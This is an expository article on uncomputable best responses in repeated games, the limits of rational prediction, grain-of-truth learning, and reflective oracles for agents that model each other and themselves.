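For a player with at least two moves, there is a computable opponent against which best responses exist but none is computable if and only if the player can earn more than its minmax payoff in the base game. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because a player can earn 3, which is more than its minmax payoff. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because a player who knows the opponent's next move can always win, so the opponent cannot punish past mistakes. A program can win every round against any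 computable opponent by running the opponent's code to find its next move and playing the move that beats it.

Matching pennies doesn't meet the condition either, and a program can do well in that game without knowing the opponent's code. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a program that beats every opponent whose computing time grows only polynomially with the number of rounds. The program assumes that it faces the first opponent on a list of all such opponents, and moves to the next whenever it loses a round. Eventually it reaches an entry that predicts every remaining move correctly. This method can fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the opponent may already have started a permanent punishment by then.

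### Would anyone submit Examiner?

Knoblauch's result didn't show that the opponent's strategy could be part of an equilibrium, so the strategy might have been a foolish choice for whoever chose it. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that such a strategy can be part of an equilibrium if the player has at least two moves and some equilibrium of the repeated game gives the player more than its minmax payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated mutual cooperation is such an equilibrium, with a payoff of 2. Deadlock has no such equilibrium, although a player can sometimes earn more than its minmax payoff of 2. Deadlock therefore has opponents like Examiner, but they can't be part of an equilibrium.

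In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Examiner and the uncomputable player described above form an equilibrium if that player also defects forever once Examiner defects outside the test rounds. Each earns 2 on average. But this equilibrium is unavailable when both players have to submit programs, because no program can carry out the uncomputable player's strategy.

Against real programs, Examiner is worse at cooperating than a simpler program that cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Two copies of the simpler program earn 2 each. Two Examiners cooperate at first, but they do so even in test rounds where the right move is D, so they eventually find each other's mistakes and earn 1 each from then on. Examiner and DefectBot are in equilibrium if only programs are allowed, but they also earn only 1 each.

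Dargaj and Simonsen also consider subgame-perfect equilibria, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy after any history, including one that contains mistakes. This rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out. Dargaj and Simonsen therefore replace permanent punishment with temporary punishment. If the opponent discovers a mistake in round T, it punishes the player until round T², so a discovery in round 1,000 leads to punishment until round 1,000,000. Finitely many mistakes don't lower a player's long-run average payoff, but infinitely many repeatedly bring the average back down to the minmax payoff.

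There is still no computable best response. A best response can make only finitely many mistakes, so if one were computable, a program could store the correct answers to those questions in a table and use the player's moves to answer the rest. That program would separate A from B, which no program can do.

### Getting close to the best response

When no program can match the best response, a player might settle for coming close. Against some opponents this is easy. Dargaj and Simonsen describe an opponent that rewards patience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects until the player first defects. If this happens in round t, the opponent then defects once in every t + 1 rounds and cooperates in the others. A player who defects from then on earns an average of (3t + 1)/(t + 1):

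| Round of first defection | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.8 |
| 99 | 2.98 |

Waiting one more round always raises a player's average, but waiting forever earns 0. So no best response exists, computable or not, although a simple program can get arbitrarily close to 3.

Against Examiner, every program falls short by at least 1. But once the permanent punishment has begun, no strategy can earn more than 1, so a program that defects from then on is playing as well as possible. It could be unfair to blame the program for an early mistake it could not avoid. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a "grace period", comparing a strategy only with others that make the same moves for some finite number of opening rounds. By this standard, DefectBot is optimal against Examiner.

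Fortnow and Whang's opponent defeats every program even with a grace period. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last, and assigns a different combination of three numbers, i, j and k, to each phase. It uses i and j to select an earlier round, then runs program i on the history up to that round. If program i takes exactly k steps and outputs the move the player actually made, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates for the whole phase.

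Any computable player is program i for some i. For every j, the player takes some number of steps to choose its move in the corresponding round, and one phase has exactly that number as its k. The opponent defects throughout that phase. Since this happens for every j, the player faces infinitely many such phases, each about as long as the whole game before it. Even if the player earned 3 in every earlier round, it earns at most 1 per round during the phase, so its average falls to about 2 by the end of the phase.

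An uncomputable player can keep the opponent cooperating forever by doing the opposite of what program i would do in each of the rounds that the opponent looks back at. These rounds are so rare that the player can defect in all the others and earn 3 on average. Every program therefore earns at least 1 less than the best possible payoff, however long its grace period. In Fortnow and Whang's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which pays 4 for defecting against a cooperator, programs earn at most 2.5 and the uncomputable player earns 4. The opponent needs only polynomial time.

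### When later rounds count for less

These gaps depend on players caring as much about the distant future as about the present. Economists more often assume that players discount later payoffs, multiplying the payoff in round t by δ^(t−1), where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. They often also multiply the total by 1 − δ, so that earning 2 in every round is worth 2.

With discounting, a best response always exists, and a program can get within any chosen margin of it. Nachbar (1996) explains in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that the program only has to plan over a long but finite stretch of the game, provided it can compute what it expects the opponent to do. For example, if δ is 0.99, everything after round 568 is worth less than 0.01 in total. A program could try every sequence of 568 moves against the opponent's code, choose the best, and lose less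 than 0.01 compared with a perfect player. Against Examiner, this plan includes only nine test rounds, and the only mistakes that matter are those Examiner would detect by round 568.

With average payoffs, the same plan would be worthless, because no finite number of rounds affects the long-run average.

Nachbar and Zame showed that some computable strategies in the discounted Prisoner's Dilemma have no computable exact best response. They were looking for a type of machine that could both find best responses and carry them out. Finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states, don't qualify because finding a best response to one may take a Turing machine, and the result shows that Turing machines don't qualify either.

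Examiner would need some changes to prove this. Suppose the right move in a test is C, but Examiner won't detect a mistake for another 1,000 rounds. Defecting gains the player 1 immediately. With δ at 0.99, losing 1 in every round after detection lowers the player's payoff by only about 0.004, discounted to the test round, so the player does better by defecting. Punishments have to be large enough to matter even after a delay. *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022) gives the first exact conditions under which a game has such strategies as part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium for all discount factors above some threshold.

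Fortnow and Whang also prove a discounted version of their theorem. It doesn't contradict Nachbar's argument, because it is about a single program that must stay close to the best response as δ approaches 1, while Nachbar's program can use a different plan for each δ. To keep the loss below 0.01, Nachbar's program has to look ahead 568 rounds when δ is 0.99 and about 5,700 when δ is 0.999, and the number keeps growing as δ approaches 1.

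Players who discount the future at a known rate therefore lose almost no payoff to uncomputability. Even with average payoffs, uncomputability could take a very long time to matter. A program that stores the right answers to Examiner's first 100 questions in a table wouldn't face a question outside the table until round 2^101, which would take about 80 trillion years to reach at a billion rounds per second. Some table of 100 moves is correct, although the program's author might not be able to work out which one.

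Planning ahead can still take far too much computation. There are about 10^171 sequences of 568 moves, and for some opponents nobody knows a method that is always much faster than trying a large share of the possibilities. For example, an opponent could defect for 100 rounds, treat the player's moves in those rounds as true-or-false values for a logical formula, and cooperate forever afterwards only if those values make the formula true. With δ at 0.99, the player would gain from finding such values if they exist, even if it had to cooperate in all 100 rounds. Finding them means solving an NP-complete problem.

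## Why rational players struggle to predict each other

Economists usually assume that players are rational. This ought to make prediction easier, because a player could work out an opponent's move from the opponent's payoffs instead of its code. But each player's best move often depends on the other's, so two rational players may each have to predict someone who is trying to predict them. If being rational means following some program, the limits on what programs can predict apply to rational players too.

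### Rationality as a program

Ken Binmore raised this problem in a two-part essay, *Modeling Rational Players* (1987, 1988). In the first part, he pointed out that theorists had at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games in which moves can reveal information, each with serious arguments in its favour. In the second, he asked what it would take to model rational players as computing machines, a question Luca Anderlini also took up in 1990. Rubinstein (1998) gives a compact account that draws on both in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*.

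Call a program perfectly rational if, against every opponent's program, its move is a best response to the opponent's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma is too easy a test. DefectBot passes it, because defecting is better whatever the opponent does, even though a player who submits DefectBot against CliqueBot earns 1 and could have earned 2. The Battle of the Sexes is harder. Both players want to make the same choice, but they disagree about which:

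| | Second player: a | Second player: b |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: b** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and match its choice, as MimicBot does. Two MimicBots run each other forever, so Rubinstein adds a rule that a player whose program never outputs a move makes a default move. Whether a perfectly rational program exists then depends on the defaults:

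- If both defaults are b, MimicBot is perfectly rational. It copies the opponent's move if there is one. If there isn't, MimicBot never outputs a move either, and both players end up choosing b.
- If one default is a and the other is b, no program is perfectly rational. A contrarian program always makes the other choice. If the player's program never outputs a move, neither does the contrarian program, and the two defaults differ.

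More generally, both players have a perfectly rational program whenever the two defaults form a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium. The two players can't both have a perfectly rational program there, for the same reason that two deterministic programs can't both predict each other.

Rubinstein doubts that this matters much for economics, and thinks that simpler limits on time, program size and observation cause the more interesting difficulties.

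### When the opponent is rational too

The opponent that always chooses differently from the other player in the Battle of the Sexes is not rational, since it always earns 0. *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) showed that programs can act rationally if they meet only rational opponents and play only games from a natural class of "solvable" games. Each player knows the other's algorithm, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

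One of Rubinstein's games shows why it helps to know that an opponent is rational:

| | Second player: a | Second player: b |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: a** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player: b** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

The second player earns more by choosing *a* in either row. A first player who knows that the second is rational can therefore expect *a* and respond with *a*, without running any code.

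This works only in limited cases. The class can't include matching pennies if programs have to choose definite moves. A player must also know in advance that its opponent is rational, because by Rice's theorem no program can always check this from the code. Canning found that rational play is possible for many other combinations of games and opponents, but no single algorithm is rational for all of them.

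### Solutions that no program can play

Even when both players are rational, there may be no program that can solve their game. Tashiro's two-stage game, for example, has solutions by backward induction, but no program can play them. The first player picks a number x, then the second player sees x and picks a number y. Each player wants to keep their own loss low. The second player's loss is x if y encodes a complete record of program x halting on input x, and x + y + 1 otherwise. The first player's loss follows the same rule with x and y exchanged.

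The second player's best answer is a record of program x running on its own code if that run halts, and 0 otherwise. A program can easily check such a record, so it can compute both players' scores. But a program that always found the best answer would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Tashiro also looked at pairs of numbers that form a Nash equilibrium, which are easy to recognise. Either both numbers are 0, or each encodes a halting record for the program that the other names. The players can settle on 0 and 0 because an equilibrium requires a good answer only to the x that the first player picks, whereas backward induction requires a good answer to every x.

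Michael Rabin described a similar game in 1957. The first player picks x, the second picks y, and the first then picks z and wins if h(z) = x + y, where h is a computable function. The second player can always win by making x + y a number that h never outputs. Rabin chose h so that infinitely many such numbers exist but no program can list infinitely many of them. A program that won against every x would produce such a list, so no program can always win as the second player.

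Both games offer infinitely many moves. *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games* (Prasad, 2009) proves that every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium made up of computable strategies, but no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every such game. Payoffs that are almost equal can make finding one impossible. Suppose that one move pays 1. The other pays 1 + 2^−t if program n halts on input n after t steps with output 0, 1 − 2^−t if it halts after t steps with any other output, and 1 if it never halts. A program that chose the better move for every n would separate the sets A and B behind Examiner's questions, which is impossible. But a player willing to lose 0.001 only has to run program n for ten steps. Prasad shows that approximate equilibria are computable in general.

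### A grain of truth

Players usually can't read each other's source code, but they can watch each other play. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat a game forever and discount later payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with a belief about the opponent's strategy, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule as it observes moves. It always plays a best response to its current belief.

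A belief contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy that the opponent actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict future play accurately and play at least an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Even a small grain of truth in a player's initial belief is enough for the player to learn to predict the opponent. Suppose the initial belief gives probability 1% to the opponent's actual strategy, and this strategy involves no randomness. The probability that the initial belief gives to the whole sequence of observed moves is then always at least 1%. This probability at least halves each time the player gives the opponent's actual next move a probability of 50% or less. That can happen at most six times, because seven halvings would take the probability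 below 1%.

The grain of truth problem is to find beliefs that meet the condition for both players at once, which is difficult because each player's actual strategy is a best response to its own belief. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, illustrate this with a version of matching pennies. Suppose each player cares only about the next round and believes that the opponent is tossing a biased coin with an unknown bias. Each player's best response is to play either heads or tails for certain, unless its estimate of the bias makes the two equally good. Neither player is then tossing a coin, so neither belief contains a grain of truth.

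A belief that covers every computable strategy may not help a player predict opponents, because the best response to that belief may be uncomputable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) avoids this problem by giving all players the same reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

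### The conflict between optimising and predicting

Nachbar argues that choosing better beliefs would not remove the difficulty. No method can learn to predict every opponent, because every method has a contrarian strategy that defeats it. Players can therefore hope to predict only a limited set of strategies, which Nachbar calls "conventional". Ideally, a player with a cautious belief would learn to predict every conventional opponent and find a best response among the conventional strategies. Two such players would predict each other and, by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, reach equilibrium.

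Nachbar requires the conventional sets to be neutral, to avoid assuming an equilibrium from the start. Among other things, neutral sets can't depend on the payoffs, must treat both players alike, and must include trivial variants of each strategy, such as the same strategy with its moves swapped. For example, the set of all strategies that depend on at most the last five rounds is neutral.

Nachbar proves that in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes, no neutral set gives both players what they need. In matching pennies, the argument goes as follows:

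1. Take any conventional strategy s for Matcher that involves no randomness. By neutrality, Mismatcher has a conventional strategy s′ that works out what s will do and plays the opposite.
2. Against s′, a Matcher who follows s loses every round. If Matcher learned to predict this, it would do better by abandoning s.
3. So if s is a best response to Matcher's belief, that belief must prevent Matcher from ever learning to predict s′, even though s′ is conventional.

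Randomising doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best response, so is every deterministic strategy it might end up following, and the argument applies to those. In the example with five rounds of memory, a player that can learn to predict all conventional opponents needs a longer memory to exploit its predictions fully, which makes its own strategy unconventional.

The theorem also covers other games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other), if the players are impatient enough. It doesn't cover very impatient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who always defect.

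Nachbar's theorem shows only that caution isn't enough to make players both optimise and predict correctly, not that learning usually fails. Players who start in equilibrium do both. The theorem also requires players to respond optimally after sequences of moves that never occur. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) follows work by Norman in 2022 and drops this requirement, which avoids the conflict between optimising and predicting correctly. Norman also found that the conflict remains in MM* games, a class with strongly opposed payoffs. The 2026 paper excludes those games and assumes a grain of truth instead of deriving one.

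### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

Foster and Young allow any beliefs and any way of learning from observed moves. In their example, the loser of each round of matching pennies buys the winner a prize:

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | Matcher wins an ice cream cone | Mismatcher wins a coke |
| **Matcher: tails** | Mismatcher wins a bag of chips | Matcher wins a milk shake |

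Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose first that they care only about the current round. Two players who make definite moves can't both predict each other in matching pennies, so for both to predict well, at least one must choose at random.

A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves are exactly equally good. Suppose that Mismatcher thinks Matcher will play heads with probability 0.127. Mismatcher will then randomise only if

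0.127 × u(buy cone) + 0.873 × u(win chips) = 0.127 × u(win coke) + 0.873 × u(buy shake)

where u is the value Mismatcher puts on each result. If these values come from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so Mismatcher can make only finitely many different predictions, and the chance that any of them ever makes the two moves equal is also zero. Therefore at least one player predicts badly in every round.

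The full theorem covers players who care about the future, under these assumptions:

- The game is close to a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each move a positive probability.
- Before play begins, a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range, changes each payoff. Both players know the distribution, but each learns only its own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, discount the future at any rates, and learn only from observed moves.

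If the random changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts shrinks to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. A player that fails keeps making substantial errors in a positive fraction of rounds, although the theorem doesn't specify how large that fraction is. They also prove a weaker result, that in any finite game whose payoffs have normally distributed errors, the same failure has a positive probability for almost all payoffs.

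An outside observer may still see a pattern. In "fictitious play", each player assumes the opponent will keep playing each move as often as it has in the past, and responds accordingly. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium even though the players keep mispredicting each other's next move.

The argument assumes that players always take the better move, however small the advantage. Foster and Young's later paper, *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, relaxes this assumption. Its players test their hypotheses about each other against recent moves and replace those that fail. They choose strategies that are only close to best responses, so they can randomise between two moves that are almost equally good.

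### Learning that simulates a computer

Many models of learning involve no predictions at all, because players simply shift towards moves that do well. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model in evolutionary biology, the share x_i of a population that plays move i changes continuously:

rate of change of x_i = x_i × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2x on average and defectors earn 1 + 2x. The share of cooperators therefore falls at the rate x(1 − x), and cooperation dies out unless everyone cooperates at the start.

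In larger games, the outcome can be impossible to work out in advance. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that for some table of payoffs, the replicator dynamic can simulate any Turing machine. The starting shares of the moves encode the machine and its input, and the shares later enter a particular region exactly when the machine halts with a particular output. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting point and region, whether play from that point will reach that region. The proof takes a known system of equations that simulates a universal Turing machine and embeds it in a game with at most about 10^17 moves, which is probably far more than necessary.

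Andrade and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can always tell whether learning will converge to an equilibrium. They reason that this is a special case of telling whether play reaches a given region, which is undecidable. Their conclusion needs a further argument, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in the proof need not contain an equilibrium.

Grim (1997) proved in *The Undecidability of the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma* that when players on an infinite grid copy their most successful neighbours, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a strategy will keep spreading.

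Learning algorithms on real computers move in separate steps instead of continuously. Andrade and colleagues also studied multiplicative weights, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator dynamic. Their bound on the gap between the two grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they could show only that multiplicative weights can simulate Turing machines for any fixed number of steps. They left open whether it can do so indefinitely. If the number of steps is fixed, anyone can find out where play will go by running the algorithm for that many steps.

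## Reflective oracles and agents that model each other

A contrarian program can defeat any predictor that always gives a definite answer, because the program can do the opposite of the prediction. This strategy doesn't work reliably against a predictor that sometimes answers at random. Fallenstein and colleagues used this idea in 2015 to define the reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs. Programs can ask it about any program, including those that consult the same oracle.

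### Questions about probabilities

The programs in this setting can toss coins as well as consult the oracle, so their outputs may be random. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that outputs 0 or 1 and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. The oracle returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and it is reflective if it follows these rules for every query:

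| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above p | Always 1 |
| Below p | Always 0 |
| Exactly p | Either, at random if necessary |

The oracle's version of the contrarian program asks about itself and does the opposite:

```
def Liar():
    if oracle(Liar, 0.5) == 1:
        return 0
    return 1
```

Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to this query. Liar then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

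- If 1 − q were above 0.5, the oracle would always have to return 1. Liar would then never output 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q were below 0.5, the oracle would always have to return 0. Liar would then always output 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random. It returns 1 half the time, and so does Liar.

A fair coin toss is therefore the only consistent answer. If Liar's query used 0.3 instead of 0.5, the oracle would have to return 1 with probability 0.7, so that Liar would output 1 with probability 0.3.

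The oracle reveals Liar's probabilities, but not what Liar will do on a particular run. In the original version, it always returns 1 for the query (Liar, 0.49) and 0 for (Liar, 0.51). A program can narrow the range further with more queries.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Liar requires one consistent probability. A reflective oracle needs consistent probabilities for every query at once, although the programs may ask about each other in endless loops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists:

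1. Imagine an infinite table that lists the probability that each program outputs 1, and the probability that the oracle returns 1 to each query. Fill it with any numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Correct each program's entry by looking at the program's next step. If the program tosses a fair coin, for example, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two ways it could continue.
3. Correct each of the oracle's entries by applying the rules to the program's listed probability. If that probability is exactly p, any entry is allowed, so one table can have many acceptable corrections.
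4. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions. It implies that some table is one of its own acceptable corrections. The oracle's entries in that table follow all the rules.

The theorem requires that any mixture of two acceptable corrections also be acceptable, so the oracle must be able to use any probability at the boundary. If it could only return a definite 0 or 1, Liar would have no consistent entry.

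This proof doesn't show how to find the table. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a procedure that approaches one. At stage k, it assigns a probability to each of the first k queries, in multiples of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs in those queries for up to k steps and checks whether the results already break a rule. If they don't, it moves on to the next query and a finer scale. If no extension of the current table works, it goes back and changes an earlier entry. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so it returns to any stage only finitely often, and the table eventually settles.

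This makes the oracle limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although there may be no way to tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is also limit-computable. A program can guess "never halts" while it runs M and switch to "halts" if M stops. Its guesses end up right, but someone who sees "never halts" can't tell whether that guess is final.

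### Why it is not a halting oracle

A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, but it need not reveal which programs halt, because its rules are looser for programs that may run forever. Suppose that M outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50%, and never halts with probability 20%. The oracle must return 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. Between those values, it may assign the remaining 20% to either output. If M never halts, the oracle may give any answer.

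Leike and colleagues prove that no program can get around this by asking cleverer questions. Suppose a program could use any reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. It could then calculate the limit-computable oracle's answers without consulting it, because whether a guess will ever change by more than a given amount is a question about halting. A new version of Liar could calculate the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite, without using randomness. No reflective oracle can be right about such a program, so the supposed method can't exist.

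### Players who consult the oracle

To choose between two moves, a player needs to know which one has the higher expected payoff. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this into a single query. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and number the moves 1 and 0. The player writes a helper program, E, that outputs 1 with probability

(expected payoff of move 1 − expected payoff of move 0 + 1) / 2

The helper program E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when move 1 is better for the player. The player queries the oracle with (E, 1/2) and plays the number it returns. E refers to the opponent's program, which queries the oracle about another helper that refers back to the first player's program. This circular reference doesn't cause an endless simulation, because each player makes one query and then moves.

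In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let heads be move 1. Suppose Matcher plays heads with probability m and Mismatcher plays heads with probability n. Matcher expects n from heads and 1 − n from tails, so Matcher's helper outputs 1 with probability n. By the same calculation, Mismatcher's helper outputs 1 with probability 1 − m.

- If n is above 1/2, Matcher always plays heads. Mismatcher then always plays tails, so n is 0, which is a contradiction.
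- If n is below 1/2, Matcher always plays tails. Mismatcher then always plays heads, so n is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- So n is 1/2, and the same reasoning about Mismatcher's choice shows that m is 1/2.

Both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle rather than from a coin toss in either program, because the oracle can answer consistently only by randomizing.

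Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, the players' moves form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows the rules when it answers their queries. Classical game theory gets the same result by treating players as special objects that can choose probabilities, whereas here they are ordinary programs in a world that other programs can describe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these players defect. Whatever the opponent does, defecting earns one unit more than cooperating, or 1/3 after scaling. If cooperating is move 1, each helper outputs 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, so the oracle returns 0 (defect) and both players earn 1. They predict each other as well as possible, but each compares its moves while holding the opponent's behaviour fixed, as causal decision theory does. Two FairBots, by contrast, cooperate because each one's move depends on what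 it can prove about the other.

### Different oracles, different equilibria

Many games have several equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that there is a reflective oracle for each. The Battle of the Sexes, for example, has three:

| Equilibrium | First player's average payoff | Second player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose *a* | 2 | 1 |
| Both choose *b* | 1 | 2 |
| Each chooses its own favourite with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

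Nothing in the definition of a reflective oracle favours one of these over the others. The players also have to consult the same oracle. If the first player's oracle leads to *a* and the second player's leads to *b*, they choose differently and both earn 0, because each responds perfectly to the opponent its own oracle describes instead of the one it is facing.

The theory doesn't explain how the players came to share the oracle that coordinates them. This is probably the most serious objection to using reflective oracles as a model of real players. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Leike and Taylor concede in their 2025 paper on limit-computable grains of truth that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind.

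### Beliefs that include the believers

The players above know each other's programs. Players who have to learn about each other face the grain of truth problem, because each one's beliefs must allow for the strategy the other actually uses.

Small solutions are easy to construct. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until somebody defects, then defect forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so both beliefs contain a grain of truth. But Leike and colleagues point out that this solution fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The best response may then be a strategy that neither player considered.

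Their own solution covers every environment that a program can compute with the help of one fixed reflective oracle. An agent's environment is everything it interacts with, including other agents. This collection contains all computable environments, and it also contains the agents that reason about it, for two reasons:

1. **The oracle can compute the agents' predictions.** A Bayesian agent predicts by averaging over all the environments in the collection, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Some of the programs in this average may never halt. The oracle fills in their missing probabilities, so the agent's predictions are complete and themselves belong to the collection.
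2. **The oracle can compute the agents' best responses.** An agent could estimate the value of two moves more and more precisely, but if they were exactly equal, it would never find out which to choose. With a query like (E, 1/2), the oracle settles a tie by returning either answer.

An environment that contains such an agent is therefore in the collection too, and other agents give it positive probability from the start.

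Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that Bayesian players with such beliefs should learn to play an approximate equilibrium of any repeated game whose rules they know. Leike and colleagues stated this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues write that the earlier paper didn't fully formulate or prove it. They prove it for infinitely repeated games with computable payoffs. They also show that it holds without the 2016 paper's assumption that players know their opponents are Bayesian.

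In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads and tails about equally often, even though a Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomness. The oracle may not be able to compute that response.

### Players who don't know the game

Both papers also consider games that need not repeat. An extensive-form game can have any number of steps, and the players may see different things along the way. If the players know the game and each other's strategies, every computable game of this kind has an equilibrium that they can compute with the oracle. Each player's strategy is a best response even after moves that the equilibrium rules out.

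Bayesian players who don't know the rules of a game can get stuck in poor strategies. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two such players play matching pennies. Matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Mismatcher always plays heads, so Matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and Mismatcher the rest. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But each strongly believed from the start that changing strategy would lead to a payoff of 0 forever, and even winning a third of the time is better. Neither ever tests this belief, even though both players' priors contain a grain of truth.

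To avoid this, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that environment for a while. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. The random choices make it try moves that a purely Bayesian agent might avoid forever. If every player does this, in any computable game the probability that a given player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. They may still respond badly to situations that never arise, since they can't learn about those.

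With a limit-computable oracle, the players' strategies are limit-computable as well.

### Avoiding the impossibility theorems

These results do not contradict the theorems of Nachbar and of Foster and Young, because each theorem relies on an assumption that fails here.

Nachbar's argument replaces a random strategy with a deterministic one that makes only moves the random strategy might make. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible within their collection of strategies. One counterexample is a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the collection appears somewhere on the list, and in the corresponding round it makes a move that the counterexample never makes.

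Foster and Young rule out exact ties between moves by varying the payoffs over a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute, with the oracle's help if necessary, which excludes almost all numbers in a continuous range. They also argue that the oracle can make two moves exactly equal in value by how it fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never halt. Foster and Young's theorem therefore does not apply to their setting, but players whose payoffs vary as Foster and Young describe would still fail to predict each other.

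### Agents that predict themselves

An ideal agent usually plans by considering every sequence of moves it could make, which takes an enormous amount of computation. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI that instead predicts its own future moves, along with the rest of the world, and chooses the next move that looks best given those predictions. Their analysis assumed that the agent's strategy was among those it considered possible for itself, but they didn't construct a set of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle. A shared oracle is easier to justify here than between separate agents, because the agent only has to share it with itself.

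Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace the agent's separate beliefs about itself and its environment with beliefs about whole "universes" that contain both. An agent's own move can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose an agent in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma assigns a 60% chance to its opponent being an exact copy that will make the same move, and a 40% chance to its opponent defecting whatever the agent does. Cooperating earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average and defecting earns 1, so this agent cooperates, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues' players defect.

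Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is natural for agents to expect such similarities. Their agents initially give more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such beliefs always connect an agent's behaviour with its environment to some extent.

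They also propose an alternative to the reflective oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It is a single predictor that averages over all universes, including universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. An oracle gives programs access to its predictions. The two approaches have different advantages:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query asks | Whether program M outputs 1 with probability above p | Whether the predictor gives a particular next bit a probability above p |
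| Programs that may never halt | The oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs | The predictor leaves the missing probability out |
| Agents' initial beliefs | Can differ | Must be the same |
| Queries before each output | No limit | A limit that the program sets before it starts asking |
| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Looks a finite number of steps ahead |

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective universal inductor exists, but they don't know whether there is only one for each set of initial beliefs. If there are several, agents may again have to agree on which to use.

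They show that agents built in either way converge to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. Agents that use the inductor must look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. This kind of equilibrium can be very weak. When agents are uncertain about the payoffs, any combination of deterministic strategies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs, for the same reason that the matching pennies players above can get stuck.

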